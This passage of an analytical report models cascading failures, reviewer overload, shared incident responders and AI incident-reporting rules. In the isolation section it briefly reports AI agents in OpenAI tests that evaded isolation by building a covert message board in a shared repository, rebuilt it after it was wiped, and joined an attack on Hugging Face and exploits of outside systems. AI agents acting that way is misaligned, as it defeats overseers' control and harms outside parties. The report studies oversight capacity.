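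CASCADE does not model the grid's layout, and *Statistical Classification of Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2010) notes that CASCADE is not explicitly related to the power flow equations. *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009) relaxes one of CASCADE's assumptions by letting the added load depend on how much the failed component was carrying. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) tracks line outages and lost electricity supply together, much as the shop's table of branching ratios tracked database and refund faults.

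The blackout of 14 August 2003 in the United States and Canada shows how overload can cause further failures. According to the two governments' joint task force, three major lines in Ohio failed within 36 minutes after touching trees. The first was carrying 44 per cent of its rated load, the next 88 per cent and the last 93 per cent. Smaller lines then became overloaded, and about 50 million people lost power. The operators didn't know that the alarm software in the local control room had stopped working almost an hour before the first line failed.

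CASCADE appears to be untested on AI systems, but the same thing could happen to monitors that share a workload. Suppose three monitoring servers each run at 70 per cent of capacity. If one fails, the other two each take over half its load, which brings them to 105 per cent. Without a rule for dropping some work, they may fail as well. An analyst who treated the servers as independent would overlook this risk and count the other two as backups.

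### Alarm floods in control rooms

Industrial plants have the same problem as the shop with 300 harmless alerts, but on a larger scale. One fault can push dozens of temperatures, pressures and flows past their limits, and each sets off its own alarm. Operators can't find the alarm that identifies the cause, so the fault gets worse and sets off more alarms. A common industry rule of thumb is that an alarm flood begins when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

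Staff at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before an explosion on 24 July 1994, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guide from Britain's safety regulator, HSE. In a separate HSE information sheet, two operators are reported to have had 275 alarms to deal with in the last 11 minutes, which averages one every 2.4 seconds.

HSE advises that each alarm should have a defined response, and that operators should have time to carry it out before the situation escalates. The shop's 300 alerts had no defined response except to close them. Suppose the reviewers in the larger shop open 50 alerts a day, of which ten are repeats of known incidents. If the software grouped the repeats, the reviewers could examine 50 incidents a day instead of 40 in the same time. But the software must not group too much. It would have been a mistake to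 file the double refunds under the deleted table because both happened on the same afternoon.

### Isolation tested on AI agents

A company can also weaken the feedback by reducing the number of new incidents that each missed incident triggers, for example by isolating the agents that an error has reached. If each missed incident in the larger shop triggered 0.9 others instead of 1.5, no burst could sustain itself, however large. The burst of 60 incidents would fall to 49 the next day and 39 the day after.

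*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tests software that records which agents have read which outputs. When an alert identifies a faulty output, the software traces everything that used it and blocks only the affected work. In one test, an AI assistant answered questions and switched a lamp on and off, following a device schedule with a corrupted entry. A separate agent controlled two other devices without reading the schedule. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began serving users. By then the error had reached 15 of 81 tasks and caused seven faulty lamp commands. Without intervention, another 13 faulty commands would follow, the first about eight seconds after the alert.

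| Response to the alert | Faulty lamp commands after it | Faulty answers to users | Healthy device commands carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the assistant's whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Quarantine all affected work | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Withdraw only the permission to use the lamp | 0 | 33 | 10 |

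Early detection mattered more here than a sophisticated response. Blocking the schedule was useless when the assistant had already read it. When the alert came before then, simply blocking it prevented every faulty command and kept all 45 answers correct, whereas quarantine kept only nine correct.

After the late alert, stopping the whole team worked as well as quarantine because the error had spread through the assistant's entire memory. Tracing is more useful when affected and healthy work are mixed. Across Zhan and colleagues' tests, Airlock preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than other methods that also blocked every faulty action.

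Airlock needs no reviewer once it has an alert, so a human backlog wouldn't slow it down. But something has to raise the alert, and a silent failure may go unnoticed for days. Airlock also depends on every message and action passing through it and on agents not trying to get around it.

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests used a shared package repository as a message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Zhan and colleagues recount that monitoring flagged the activity, but its significance wasn't apparent and the run continued. Staff later stopped the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The cause was probably still present, because the new agents could still reach a shared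 repository, so this is probably not a case of overload outlasting its cause, though it resembles one.

Paul and Nandy found that circuit breakers and component isolation also kept failures from spreading, though they tested only one system. They say a breaker for AI must monitor answer quality as well as error codes, because most AI failures return a normal status code. An ordinary breaker would stop a retry storm but would not block wrong answers.

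### Proposals without such tests

In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) propose treating an AI agent as a stack of layers, from hardware and data up to the agent's decisions. Monitoring would look for anomalies that appear in several layers together, such as a change in the data followed by lower model confidence and then unusual decisions. They also suggest checkpoints between layers, backup components and a map of which layers depend on which. They present these as research directions and report no experiments.

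Some of the proposals could make an overload worse. Xing and Lin suggest that a checkpoint could send an output to a person when the model is very uncertain, and that a system could add checks when risk is high. Both would add the most work when reviewers are already busiest. Suppose a burst of uncertain outputs adds ten alerts a day to a team that can examine 40. The team can then examine only 30 of the incidents already arriving, and the tipping point falls from 54 a day to about 30, which is the shop's normal level. Any such rule needs a limit on how many cases it can send to reviewers, and a safe default for the rest.

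Some developers already restrict how far agents can affect each other. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's Managed Agents framework limits how many agents can run at once in a session and how many levels deep they can delegate, and keeps sub-agents' contexts separate. If fewer agents read each mistake, the branching ratio should fall, as in the rough calculation from Vaid's cheating experiments. The size of the effect in this framework remains to be measured.

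Russo (2026), in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, applies a branching ratio to software projects in which AI agents work on many changes at once. Two changes are linked if they are open at the same time and modify the same file. If a fault crosses each link with probability q, and a change that it reaches has κ further links on average, then

R = qκ,

where R is the branching ratio. Faults can keep spreading when q is above 1/κ. Russo calculated this threshold for public projects with 33,105 changes by AI agents. It was below 5 per cent in only 13 of 2,731 projects, but those 13 contained 42.5 per cent of the changes.

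The probability q depends partly on how many copied faults reviewers miss. Suppose κ is 20, so the threshold is 5 per cent. If one link in ten leads an agent to copy a fault and reviewers miss 30 per cent of the copies, q is 3 per cent and R is 0.6. If overloaded reviewers miss 60 per cent, q doubles to 6 per cent and R rises to 1.2. Russo allows for overload and spread to combine in this way, but also treats review overload as a rival explanation. If failures rise sharply once a project gets busy, faults may be spreading between changes, or reviewers may be letting more unrelated faults through. To tell these apart, researchers could compare projects with similar review capacity but different thresholds. If overload alone were responsible, failures would start to rise at the same level of activity in all of them.

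Nobody knows the real value of q. Russo tried to measure it by inserting faults into 20 pairs of recorded changes, but none gave a usable result, because a recorded change can't react to a fault. Russo's proposal to admit new changes only while κ stays below 1/q therefore can't be used yet. Nobody has tested Russo's conjecture that, for the same cost, holding back linked changes prevents more spread than pausing agents.

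### Cutting work, pausing or holding staff in reserve

The larger shop can respond to the burst of 60 incidents in three ways, each of which raises the tipping point. It can shed load by giving the agents half their usual tasks, which cuts new incidents from 20 a day to 10. It can pause deployment, which stops incidents from new tasks, although wrong data already in the system still triggers more. Or it can call in reserve reviewers to examine 10 more incidents a day.

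| Measure | Incidents fall if they are below | Last evening to decide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 a day | – |
| Half the usual tasks | 74 a day | Day 3 |
| Reserve reviewers | 77 a day | Day 3 |
| Complete pause | 94 a day | Day 5 |
| Complete pause and reserve reviewers | 117 a day | Day 6 |

If the shop acts on the first evening, it is enough to pause the agents completely for one day or halve their tasks for two. Either way, the shop loses one day of the agents' work. If it waits until the evening of day 5, only a complete pause works without extra staff, and it has to last five days. If the agents restarted after four, there would be 56 incidents the next day, just over the tipping point, and the number would start growing again. From the evening of day 6, a pause alone is too late because the missed incidents trigger more than enough others to replace themselves.

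Reserve reviewers are more useful if they are already on duty when the burst arrives. With a permanent capacity of 50 incidents a day, the burst of 60 would shrink to 52 the next day and 39 the day after, without anyone having to recognise an emergency. On normal days utilisation would be 60 per cent, which a manager might mistake for overstaffing. The reserve costs a quarter of the review team's budget year-round, so a prompt pause is probably cheaper if such bursts are rare.

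Someone has to order a pause in time, but on the first evening the shop has little reason to, because the faulty update is gone and 60 incidents could be the peak. An automatic rule could cut the agents' tasks whenever reviewers leave more than ten incidents unopened in a day. It would take effect on the first evening of the larger burst, when 20 are unopened, but not in the smaller burst, when exactly ten are. The rule would have to let the agents finish any action that is dangerous to interrupt, such as a database migration, before it stopped new work.

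## When many organisations need the same responders

The shop's reserve staff can come from outside. Many companies pay a firm to send specialists after a serious incident, and such a firm can serve many clients with a few teams because the clients rarely call at the same time. Suppose a firm has 100 clients, each needs help once every two years on average, and each job occupies a team for ten days. On average, 1.4 teams are at work at any given time. If the calls are independent, five teams are enough to help 99 per cent of callers immediately.

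Suppose a faulty update to a popular AI model causes incidents at 30 of those clients on the same day. Five get a team immediately, the last five wait 50 days, and the average wait is 25 days. Every client could have tested its plan beforehand and found a team free, because its own records don't show how many others use the same model.

Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, explain that insurers' standard calculation multiplies the expected number of claims by the average cost of a claim, which is correct only if the two are independent. A shortage of responders links them, because each claim costs more in a year when many victims are waiting for help. Multiplying the two averages then understates the loss, as it does with the number of cyberattacks and their success rate in Murray and colleagues' method. Awiszus and colleagues add that cyber incidents,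 unlike storms, have no simple geographical limits, so insuring companies in different regions offers little protection.

### An epidemic among an insurer's clients

Cyber-insurance policies often promise help from experts as well as money. Hillairet and Lopez (2021), in *Propagation of cyber incidents in an insurance portfolio*, model how a mass attack affects an insurer's ability to keep that promise. Their model has separate parts for the spread of the attack, its effect on one insurer's clients and the response.

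For the spread, they use models from epidemiology. The simplest is the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered or removed (R). For a computer attack, "removed" means that a victim has stopped infecting others, even if its own systems still don't work. If S, I and R are shares of the population, they change as follows:

dS/dt = −βSI
dI/dt = βSI − γI
dR/dt = γI

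Here β is the rate at which an infected company would infect others if all of them were susceptible, and 1/γ is the average time it stays infectious. At the start, each infected company therefore infects β/γ others on average, which is the branching ratio. Unlike a Hawkes process, this model has a limited number of potential victims, so the attack slows as fewer susceptible companies remain.

Hillairet and Lopez assume that an insurer's clients catch the infection from the outside world and not from one another, since they are a tiny part of the population. A susceptible client's risk of infection at time t is then βI(t). A client infected at time T needs help for a random time U, and the number who need help at time t is

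A(t) = number of clients with T ≤ t < T + U.

If each of n clients has a probability p of needing help at that moment, A has mean np and variance np(1 − p). For a large insurer it approximately follows a bell curve, so the chance that more clients need help than the insurer's capacity C is

P(A > C) ≈ 1 − Φ((C − np) / √(np(1 − p))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve.

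In *How to anticipate the impact of a massive cyber attack?*, Hillairet and Lopez (2020) simulate an attack like WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware attack that spread by itself between vulnerable Windows computers. They examine how the reactions of the insurer and its clients change the outcome. WannaCry spread for only about a week, but recovery could take months or years, so the model needs separate times for spreading and for assistance. Hillairet and Lopez acknowledge that public data are too scarce to establish how long responses take during such attacks.

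A smaller example shows how quickly demand for help can grow. Suppose 1,000 of an insurer's clients use the vulnerable software, each victim spreads the attack for eight hours on average, and the initial branching ratio is 1.5. Every victim needs three days of help. The table compares this attack with a weaker and a stronger one. All three start from very few infected companies.

| Branching ratio at the start | Clients infected in total | Clients needing help at once, at the peak |
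|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 310 | about 125 |
| 1.5 | 580 | about 440 |
| 2.25 | 850 | about 780 |

If 580 incidents happened independently over a year, about five clients would need help at any one time, compared with 440 at the peak in the middle row. Countermeasures that make the attack one-fifth less contagious, as in the first row, cut the number of victims by almost half and the peak by more than two-thirds.

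Chance has little effect on these peaks. In the middle row, the standard deviation is only about 16 clients, so an insurer that could help 480 at once would almost certainly cope. In the last row, the same insurer would fall 300 clients short. The main uncertainty is how contagious the next attack will be, and having more clients does not reduce it.

### When the insurer runs out of help

Hillairet and Lopez write that when responders are saturated, either each intervention becomes more expensive or the insurer can't honour its contracts because nobody is available to do the work. In the second case, an insurer may have enough cash to pay every claim and still be unable to find a specialist for a client whose systems are down.

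A shortage of responders could also make the attack itself worse. If overworked responders took 12 hours instead of eight to disconnect each victim, the branching ratio would rise from 1.5 to 2.25, and the example would move from the middle row to the last. This is the same feedback from overload, but across a whole economy. The insurer's model leaves out this feedback because one insurer's clients are too few to change the course of the epidemic. That is reasonable for a single insurer with its own staff, but less so if all insurers hire from the same few response firms.

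### Two extensions of the model

*Cyber contagion* (Hillairet, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) presents the first extension, which adds connections between industries. Each industry has its own S, I and R, and a table of rates describes how strongly each industry infects every other. The researchers estimated these rates from OECD data and again simulated an attack like WannaCry. They also allowed for imperfect protection, because a large company can take a long time to repair all its computers and some employees will always open a deceptive email. Besides the spread of a virus, the rates can represent supply chain failures, in which a company may suffer because its supplier has stopped working.

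Suppose two industries are the same size, and each infected company initially infects an average of 0.8 companies in its own industry and 0.6 in the other. The attack would die out in either industry alone, but the branching ratio across both is 1.4. The attack therefore eventually infects about half of the vulnerable companies in each industry, so an insurer that covers both is less diversified than it looks.

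This version leaves out response capacity. Hillairet and colleagues explain that they wanted to study the network and that the earlier treatment of assistance would be easy to add.

The second extension makes the epidemic itself random. In *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion*, Hillairet, Lopez and Sopgoui (2026) let infection rates fluctuate over time and divide companies into subsidiaries that can infect one another. They applied the model to attacks by the ransomware group LockBit between May and July 2024 and to 2,929 companies in the Paris region. The model gives a 50 per cent chance that the insurer's losses over a 100-day episode stay within the equivalent of two days of revenue.

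The 2026 version doesn't restore the capacity limit. In its loss formula, an infected subsidiary loses a random share of its revenue for a random length of time, regardless of how many responders are free. If a company loses 20 per cent of its revenue for ten days, the loss equals two days of revenue. If it first has to wait 25 days for a team, as in the example of the 30 clients, the loss rises to seven days. An insurer could include this delay by making the length of the outage depend on the number of clients already waiting.

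### The response firms in October 2026

On 29 October 2026, the Israeli response firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first six months of the year. They included an American company that criminals were extorting, a cryptocurrency company and several European firms. Satter (2026) reports this in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, as part of a Reuters survey of 16 response, technology and insurance firms. Most of the firms reported sharp increases in October, many between 30 and 100 per cent, but some saw none.

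| Firm | October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks as a year earlier |
| Cisco | More than twice its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, but severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% |
| Sophos | Level, but billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Level |

Sygnia is the only firm that Reuters names as turning away victims, although Reuters mentions that others have publicly discussed doing so. The security company Palo Alto Networks described an acute shortage of capacity across the industry. A firm that normally runs at 80 per cent utilisation reaches its limit when work grows by 25 per cent, so many of the reported increases were large enough to overload such a firm.

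Incident counts alone don't show how much work responders face. Sophos's count didn't change, but its billable hours rose by nearly a quarter, which would take a firm from 80 to 98 per cent utilisation. A rising count can also overstate the strain. Rapid7's total rose but its number of severe incidents didn't, and its vice-president Christiaan Beek was wary of the claim that AI-equipped hackers were overwhelming defenders.

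The firms also measured different things. Some counted incidents and others counted requests for help, and they compared October with different periods. Requests can exaggerate a surge because a victim that one firm rejects will call another, so several firms may record requests from the same company. Response firms also have a commercial interest in reports of rising danger.

Part of the increase was a steady rise over the year. Max Henderson, who leads Kroll's incident response, said that each month of 2026 had been busier than the one before (Hinton, 2026, *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says*). A firm can hire for a steady rise if it can find the people, but a cluster leaves no time to hire. The October figures probably reflect both a steady rise and a cluster, and yearly comparisons can't separate them.

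A contract with a response firm gives only limited protection. Another firm in the survey, GuidePoint Security, received five times as many calls for response teams from its regular customers, so the queue may be long even if the firm accepts no new clients. Guaranteeing priority to one customer makes the others wait longer. Before relying on such a contract, the shop should ask how many customers the firm can help at once, and how many of them depend on the same AI model or cloud provider.

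Sygnia's chief executive told Reuters that the gang was also short of capacity and asked the American company to wait when it tried to pay its ransom.

### Breach reports in Japan

Monthly counts from Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, show a much sharper break than the response firms' figures. The table uses the reports of unauthorised access in the commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, a summary of recent leaks of personal data.

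| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was five times September's. The 2,094 reports since April already exceeded the 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year, according to *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com. The counts are provisional and exclude reports made through other authorities, such as those from banks and telecommunications companies.

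However, the 830 reports may represent fewer than 830 attacks, because a supplier and its client may both report the same event, as the Personal Information Protection Commission notes. Later figures show how large this effect can be. ASCII.jp's *今年は情報流出が多すぎた！ あなたが選ぶ2026年の重大サイバー事件トップ5は？* (2026) lists 85 data leaks disclosed by listed companies and their subsidiaries for the week of 2 to 8 November, 56 of which came through a single email service. Jiji Press' *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* reports that an attack on one customer-data service on 13 November caused breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that one attack would produce more reports than the regulator received between April and mid-October.

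Announcement dates can also create false clusters. Mynavi News' *【一覧】焼肉きんぐ、第一生命、佐川急便……9月末から相次いだ不正アクセスを整理* (2026) points out that companies need time to discover and investigate a break-in, so a burst of announcements doesn't prove that the attacks happened at the same time.

These objections matter more for a model of attackers than for a model of responders. A technician may need to investigate the email service only once, but 56 companies still have to warn their customers, call their lawyers and answer the regulator. The right count depends on which responders are short of time. It is the number of reports for the regulator's clerks, and closer to the number of separate break-ins for forensic specialists.

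### Attacks made with AI and failures of AI

Most of the autumn's incidents were attacks on ordinary computer systems, and nobody knows in how many of them the attackers used AI. An AI tool that criminals use to break into a company is doing what its user wants, whereas the shop's agent fails its own operator when it pays refunds twice. An incident can be both an attack and a failure of this kind, as in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents found and exploited weaknesses in outside systems, including some of the Australian government's. ITPro's *Security firms face doubling in incidents thanks to AI* mentions these agents alongside the criminal attacks.

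The attacks are weak evidence of how often AI systems fail. Criminals choose their targets, share successful methods and may strike when defenders are busy, while a faulty agent does none of this deliberately. The October increase is therefore a poor basis for estimating the baseline rate or branching ratio of failures like the shop's. Detection delays may also differ, since a ransomware gang announces itself to collect its money, while an agent's wrong answers can go unnoticed for days.

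The attacks are much better evidence about the responders. They show that a large response firm can run out of teams, that its regular customers can all call at once, and that the hours per case can rise even when the number of cases doesn't. These facts apply to any incident that needs the same specialists. If an AI agent had broken into another company's network in October, the case would have joined the same queue as those of the criminals' victims. The double-refund problem would probably have gone to the shop's own engineers or to the company that supplies the model. The supplier's support staff are also shared between customers, but the surge provides no evidence about them.

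Nobody appears to have tested epidemic models of this kind on failures of AI systems. They would suit a fault that passes between organisations, such as a corrupted record that one company's agents copy to another's, but not a faulty model update, which reaches every customer directly. To model such an update, an analyst could keep the part of the insurer's model that counts who needs help and replace the epidemic with a shock that hits many clients at once.

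### A supervisor with twice as many reports as it can investigate

Regulators and other supervisors are shared responders too, because every organisation sends its reports to the same office. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated a supervisor that receives twice as much work as it can do, a utilisation of 2. It gets an average of 42 reports a month about risks and incidents involving AI models, with 25 from ordinary users, 12 from crowdsourced tests and five from experts. Its backlog grows under any rule that requires it to investigate each report properly.

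Each report has a potential damage d and an accessibility a between 0 and 1, which measures how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem. Its priority is

log(1 + a × d).

The researchers compared four rules for choosing which report the supervisor takes next, with 100 simulated runs of 15 months for each rule. The rules are order of arrival, random choice, highest priority, and priority with a bonus for covering different types of risk. The last column of the table divides average damage by average effort.

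| Rule | Average effort per report | Average potential damage | Damage per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 8.6 | 181 | 21 |
| Random | 8.2 | 205 | 25 |
| Highest priority | 11.2 | 559 | 50 |
| Priority and variety | 9.7 | 458 | 47 |

When the supervisor ranks reports by priority instead of taking them in order of arrival, it addresses more than twice as much potential damage with the same effort. But the ones it selects take longer, so it closes about 23 per cent fewer reports. The bonus for variety reduces performance only slightly by this measure.

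The choice of rule also affects which reports arrive later. In a further simulation, each group's willingness to report changes every month according to

I(t + 1) = I(t) + g × (π − b) × I(t),

where π is the share of the group's reports that the supervisor processes, b the share the group expects and g the speed of adjustment. Willingness stays between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose users expect the supervisor to process half of their reports, it processes a tenth, and g is 0.2. Their willingness then falls by 8 per cent a month and reaches the minimum in the ninth month. Meanwhile, each type of risk becomes rarer when the supervisor deals with reports about it and gradually returns when it doesn't.

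When the supervisor prioritised the most serious reports, experts reported more over time, while users and crowdsourced testers reported less. Security and alignment risks declined, but problems with content moderation and user experience came back. Cebrian and colleagues warn that this can distort the supervisor's view of the risks. A fall in user complaints may mean that a problem is disappearing or that users have given up, and the supervisor can't tell which from the number of complaints alone.

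Much of this follows from the assumptions. The researchers gave expert reports higher potential damage, and in their model only experts report alignment problems, so a rule that gives priority to higher damage was bound to favour experts. They also tested the ranking on 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content. Software toxicity scores set both the effort and the damage, so the test shows how the rule sorts a large collection, but recorded conversations can't be used to tell whether real users stop reporting when nobody responds.

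The simulation also leaves out clusters, because its reports arrive independently at constant rates. Suppose a regulator had enough staff to process reports a fifth faster than they arrived in Japan in September. After the first 16 days of October, it would have about 640 unprocessed reports. Even if the rate returned to September's level the next day, clearing them would take more than ten months. Ranking by priority would put the worst cases first, but dozens of those might be about the same email service. The regulator could save far more time by grouping reports that share a supplier before ranking the groups.

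## What incident records and reporting rules can reveal

If the number of reported AI incidents doubles, AI systems may have become less reliable, or people may be using them twice as much. To tell which, an analyst has to divide the count by exposure, such as the number of tasks.

Useful public data exist on self-driving cars because California makes companies that test them report disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. A disengagement is not a crash. Rong Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements from four companies' tests between December 2017 and November 2019, together with the miles driven. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per 1,000 miles. Zoox had 58, but its rate was seven times Waymo's.

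Even these rates need careful interpretation, because a cautious test driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, and dangerous driving doesn't appear in the data if nobody takes over.

### Measuring overdispersion

Pan and colleagues wanted to know whether each company was improving. They assumed that a company's disengagements in month t follow a Poisson model with mean

miles driven × e^(α + βt),

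where α sets the starting rate and β the monthly change. If β is −0.07, the rate falls by about 7 per cent a month. They then measured how far the actual counts strayed from the fitted ones:

φ = 1/(n − p) × Σ (actual − expected)² / expected.

Here n is the number of months and p is the number of values estimated from the data, which is two (α and β). In a Poisson model the variance equals the mean, so φ should be close to 1. A φ well above 1 indicates overdispersion.

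The two deployments with 72 incidents a year both average 1.4 incidents a week. φ should be about 1 for the deployment that follows the Poisson model, but it is about 6.4 for the one with two sixteen-incident weeks, which contribute 94 per cent of the sum.

When counts are overdispersed, ordinary Poisson calculations make estimates look too precise. The usual correction, called quasi-Poisson, multiplies each standard error by √φ. The intervals in the table include this correction.

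| Company | φ | Estimated monthly change in rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 1.12 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

The correction matters most for Waymo, where it raises the standard error for β from 0.011 to 0.016. The uncorrected interval runs from −4.2 to +0.1 per cent, which is weak evidence of improvement. Chance alone would produce a trend at least as large as the one observed about one time in 18 before the correction and about one time in five after it, so Pan and colleagues recommend further monitoring rather than a report of progress.

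Waymo may still have improved. The data are compatible with a fall of 2.1 per cent a month, which would cut the rate by 40 per cent in two years, but also with a rise. Pony AI's counts are even more overdispersed, but its estimated improvement is steep enough to remain evident after the correction.

### Why incidents bunch together

The correction widens the error but doesn't explain the extra variation. Pan and colleagues suggest clustered months, changes in a company's fleet and a different mix of routes as possible reasons, but φ can't be used to distinguish between them. Similarly, a manager at the shop who sees sixteen incidents in a week can't tell from the count alone why there were so many.

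| Explanation | Example | Data that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | A faulty update breaks several agents | The incidents involve updated agents and stop when engineers withdraw the update |
| Triggering | Agents copy an error from a damaged table | Each later incident used the output of an earlier one |
| Changing use | The shop moves its catalogue to a new database | Tasks increase as much as incidents do |
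| Reporting delay | An audit finds months of old faults | The incidents began at different times but entered the log together |

Reporting delays are the easiest to check, as long as the log records when each failure began. If half of the shop's 72 yearly incidents are silent and only a quarterly audit finds them, each audit adds nine incidents to a single week's count. An investigation can have the same effect because staff search harder than usual. Anthropic's staff found an intrusion from January 2026 only while investigating others that summer.

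The shop can also easily check whether a change in use explains the incidents if it counts its agents' tasks. An ordinary week in the clustered deployment has 0.8 incidents, so sixteen in a week would be normal only if the agents did twenty times their usual work. If they did twice as much, most of the excess would still need another explanation. The tasks may also have become harder, so the shop should count each type of task separately.

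Shared causes and triggering are much harder to tell apart. Someone who fits a Hawkes model only to the times of incidents can mistake one for the other, since both put incidents close together. Suppose updated agents do half of the shop's tasks but account for 15 of the 16 incidents. If the incidents were independent, this would be strong evidence against the update, because a result at least that lopsided would occur only about once in 3,900 such weeks if the update made no difference. If one incident among the updated agents triggered the other fourteen, the log would look the same, but the shop would have only two independent incidents to learn from.

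Records of which agent read which output would help here, as would releasing the update gradually. The shop could divide its agents into groups that share no data and update each group on a different, randomly chosen day. If the update is faulty, incidents should appear in one group after another as each receives it. If incidents are instead triggering one another, they should stay within the group where they began.

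A cluster of incidents can have more than one explanation. For example, a faulty update may cause the first three incidents, those three may trigger ten more, and the investigation may uncover three older ones.

### What a useful record contains

To separate these explanations, and to estimate the quantities in the repair and queueing models, the shop needs the following for each incident:

- the times when the failure began, when someone noticed it, when the harm stopped and when the system and its safeguards were fully restored
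- the date when staff entered it in the log
- the versions of the model, instructions and tools, and the supplier of each
- the earlier outputs that the system had used, and the other systems that used its own output
- the severity, with near misses included
- the repair, and whether the same failure returned
- the number of alerts and incidents waiting when the failure began, the number of staff free to deal with them, and the hours they eventually spent

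Few organisations would think of the last item, but it changes how one reads the others. On the bad Tuesday, the double refunds went unnoticed for eighteen hours. From that figure alone, the shop might blame the monitor and buy a better one. If the record also shows that over a hundred alerts were waiting, the shop can see that the monitor raised an alert but no engineer was free to read it.

Pan and colleagues also propose recording the permissions the system checked, changes to an agent's memory, handovers between agents and human interventions. Companies could hide sensitive content as long as investigators could still reconstruct what happened.

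The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, but even perfect incident forms aren't enough to calculate an incident rate, because nobody fills one in for a week when nothing goes wrong. An operator also has to keep a separate record of exposure by counting its agents' tasks every week, including weeks without incidents.

Public records of AI agents don't yet meet this standard. Pan and colleagues point out that collections of incident reports help engineers find similar cases but don't include the amount of use. Experiments have recorded agents' failures in detail, but mostly on simulated tasks or with faults the researchers inserted. There is no long public record of agents in real use that links each failure to exposure, software versions and repairs. Detailed field data often belong to companies that don't publish them.

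### What the reporting laws require

Reporting laws could help to fill this gap. The main ones that apply to AI treat related incidents quite differently.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 | Treatment of related incidents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | No working rule for combining minor incidents |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, most powerful general-purpose models | Reporting duty applies since August 2025 | A report for each serious incident, with connected patterns as supporting information |
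| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | Damage thresholds refer to a single incident |
| EU financial rules (DORA) | Apply since January 2025 | Firms must combine smaller incidents with the same apparent root cause |

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants, to report "serious incidents". Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that harm must nearly always have happened already for an incident to count. Violations of fundamental rights are a partial exception. The European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance that the article also covers widespread infringements, which are breaches of EU law that harm people in several countries. Even so, companies don't have to report a series of minor failures.

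A reporting rule that covers only serious incidents hides most clusters. If one incident in fifty is serious, a week with sixteen incidents produces no reports 72 per cent of the time. It produces two or more, the minimum needed to suspect a cluster, only 4 per cent of the time.

Providers probably won't have to file even these reports before December 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postpones the main rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include the ones that define them.

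The amendments may make some shared causes easier to spot. With some exceptions, providers that developed both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model behind it will report incidents to the European Union's AI Office instead of to national authorities. The AI Office could then notice that one model had failed in several of its developer's products. Reports about other companies' products that use the same model will usually still go to national authorities.

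Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to track and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under the Code, developers should also report any patterns from monitoring, such as near misses, that may be connected to the incident.

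These deadlines apply to each incident separately, so a cluster also increases the number of reports due. A developer with ten unresolved incidents must submit an update every three days on average, and the staff who write the updates may be the same people trying to fix the incidents.

California's SB 53 covers developers of the most advanced models. Gomez and colleagues, who examined the law as it stood in April 2026, found no provision for adding incidents together. To meet the law's thresholds, an incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Suppose a faulty model update causes thirty accidents, each of which seriously injures two people. The sixty injuries exceed the threshold if the whole update counts as one incident, but not if each accident is counted separately. The law also has one trigger that doesn't require confirmed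 harm, for a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls.

### How DORA combines incidents

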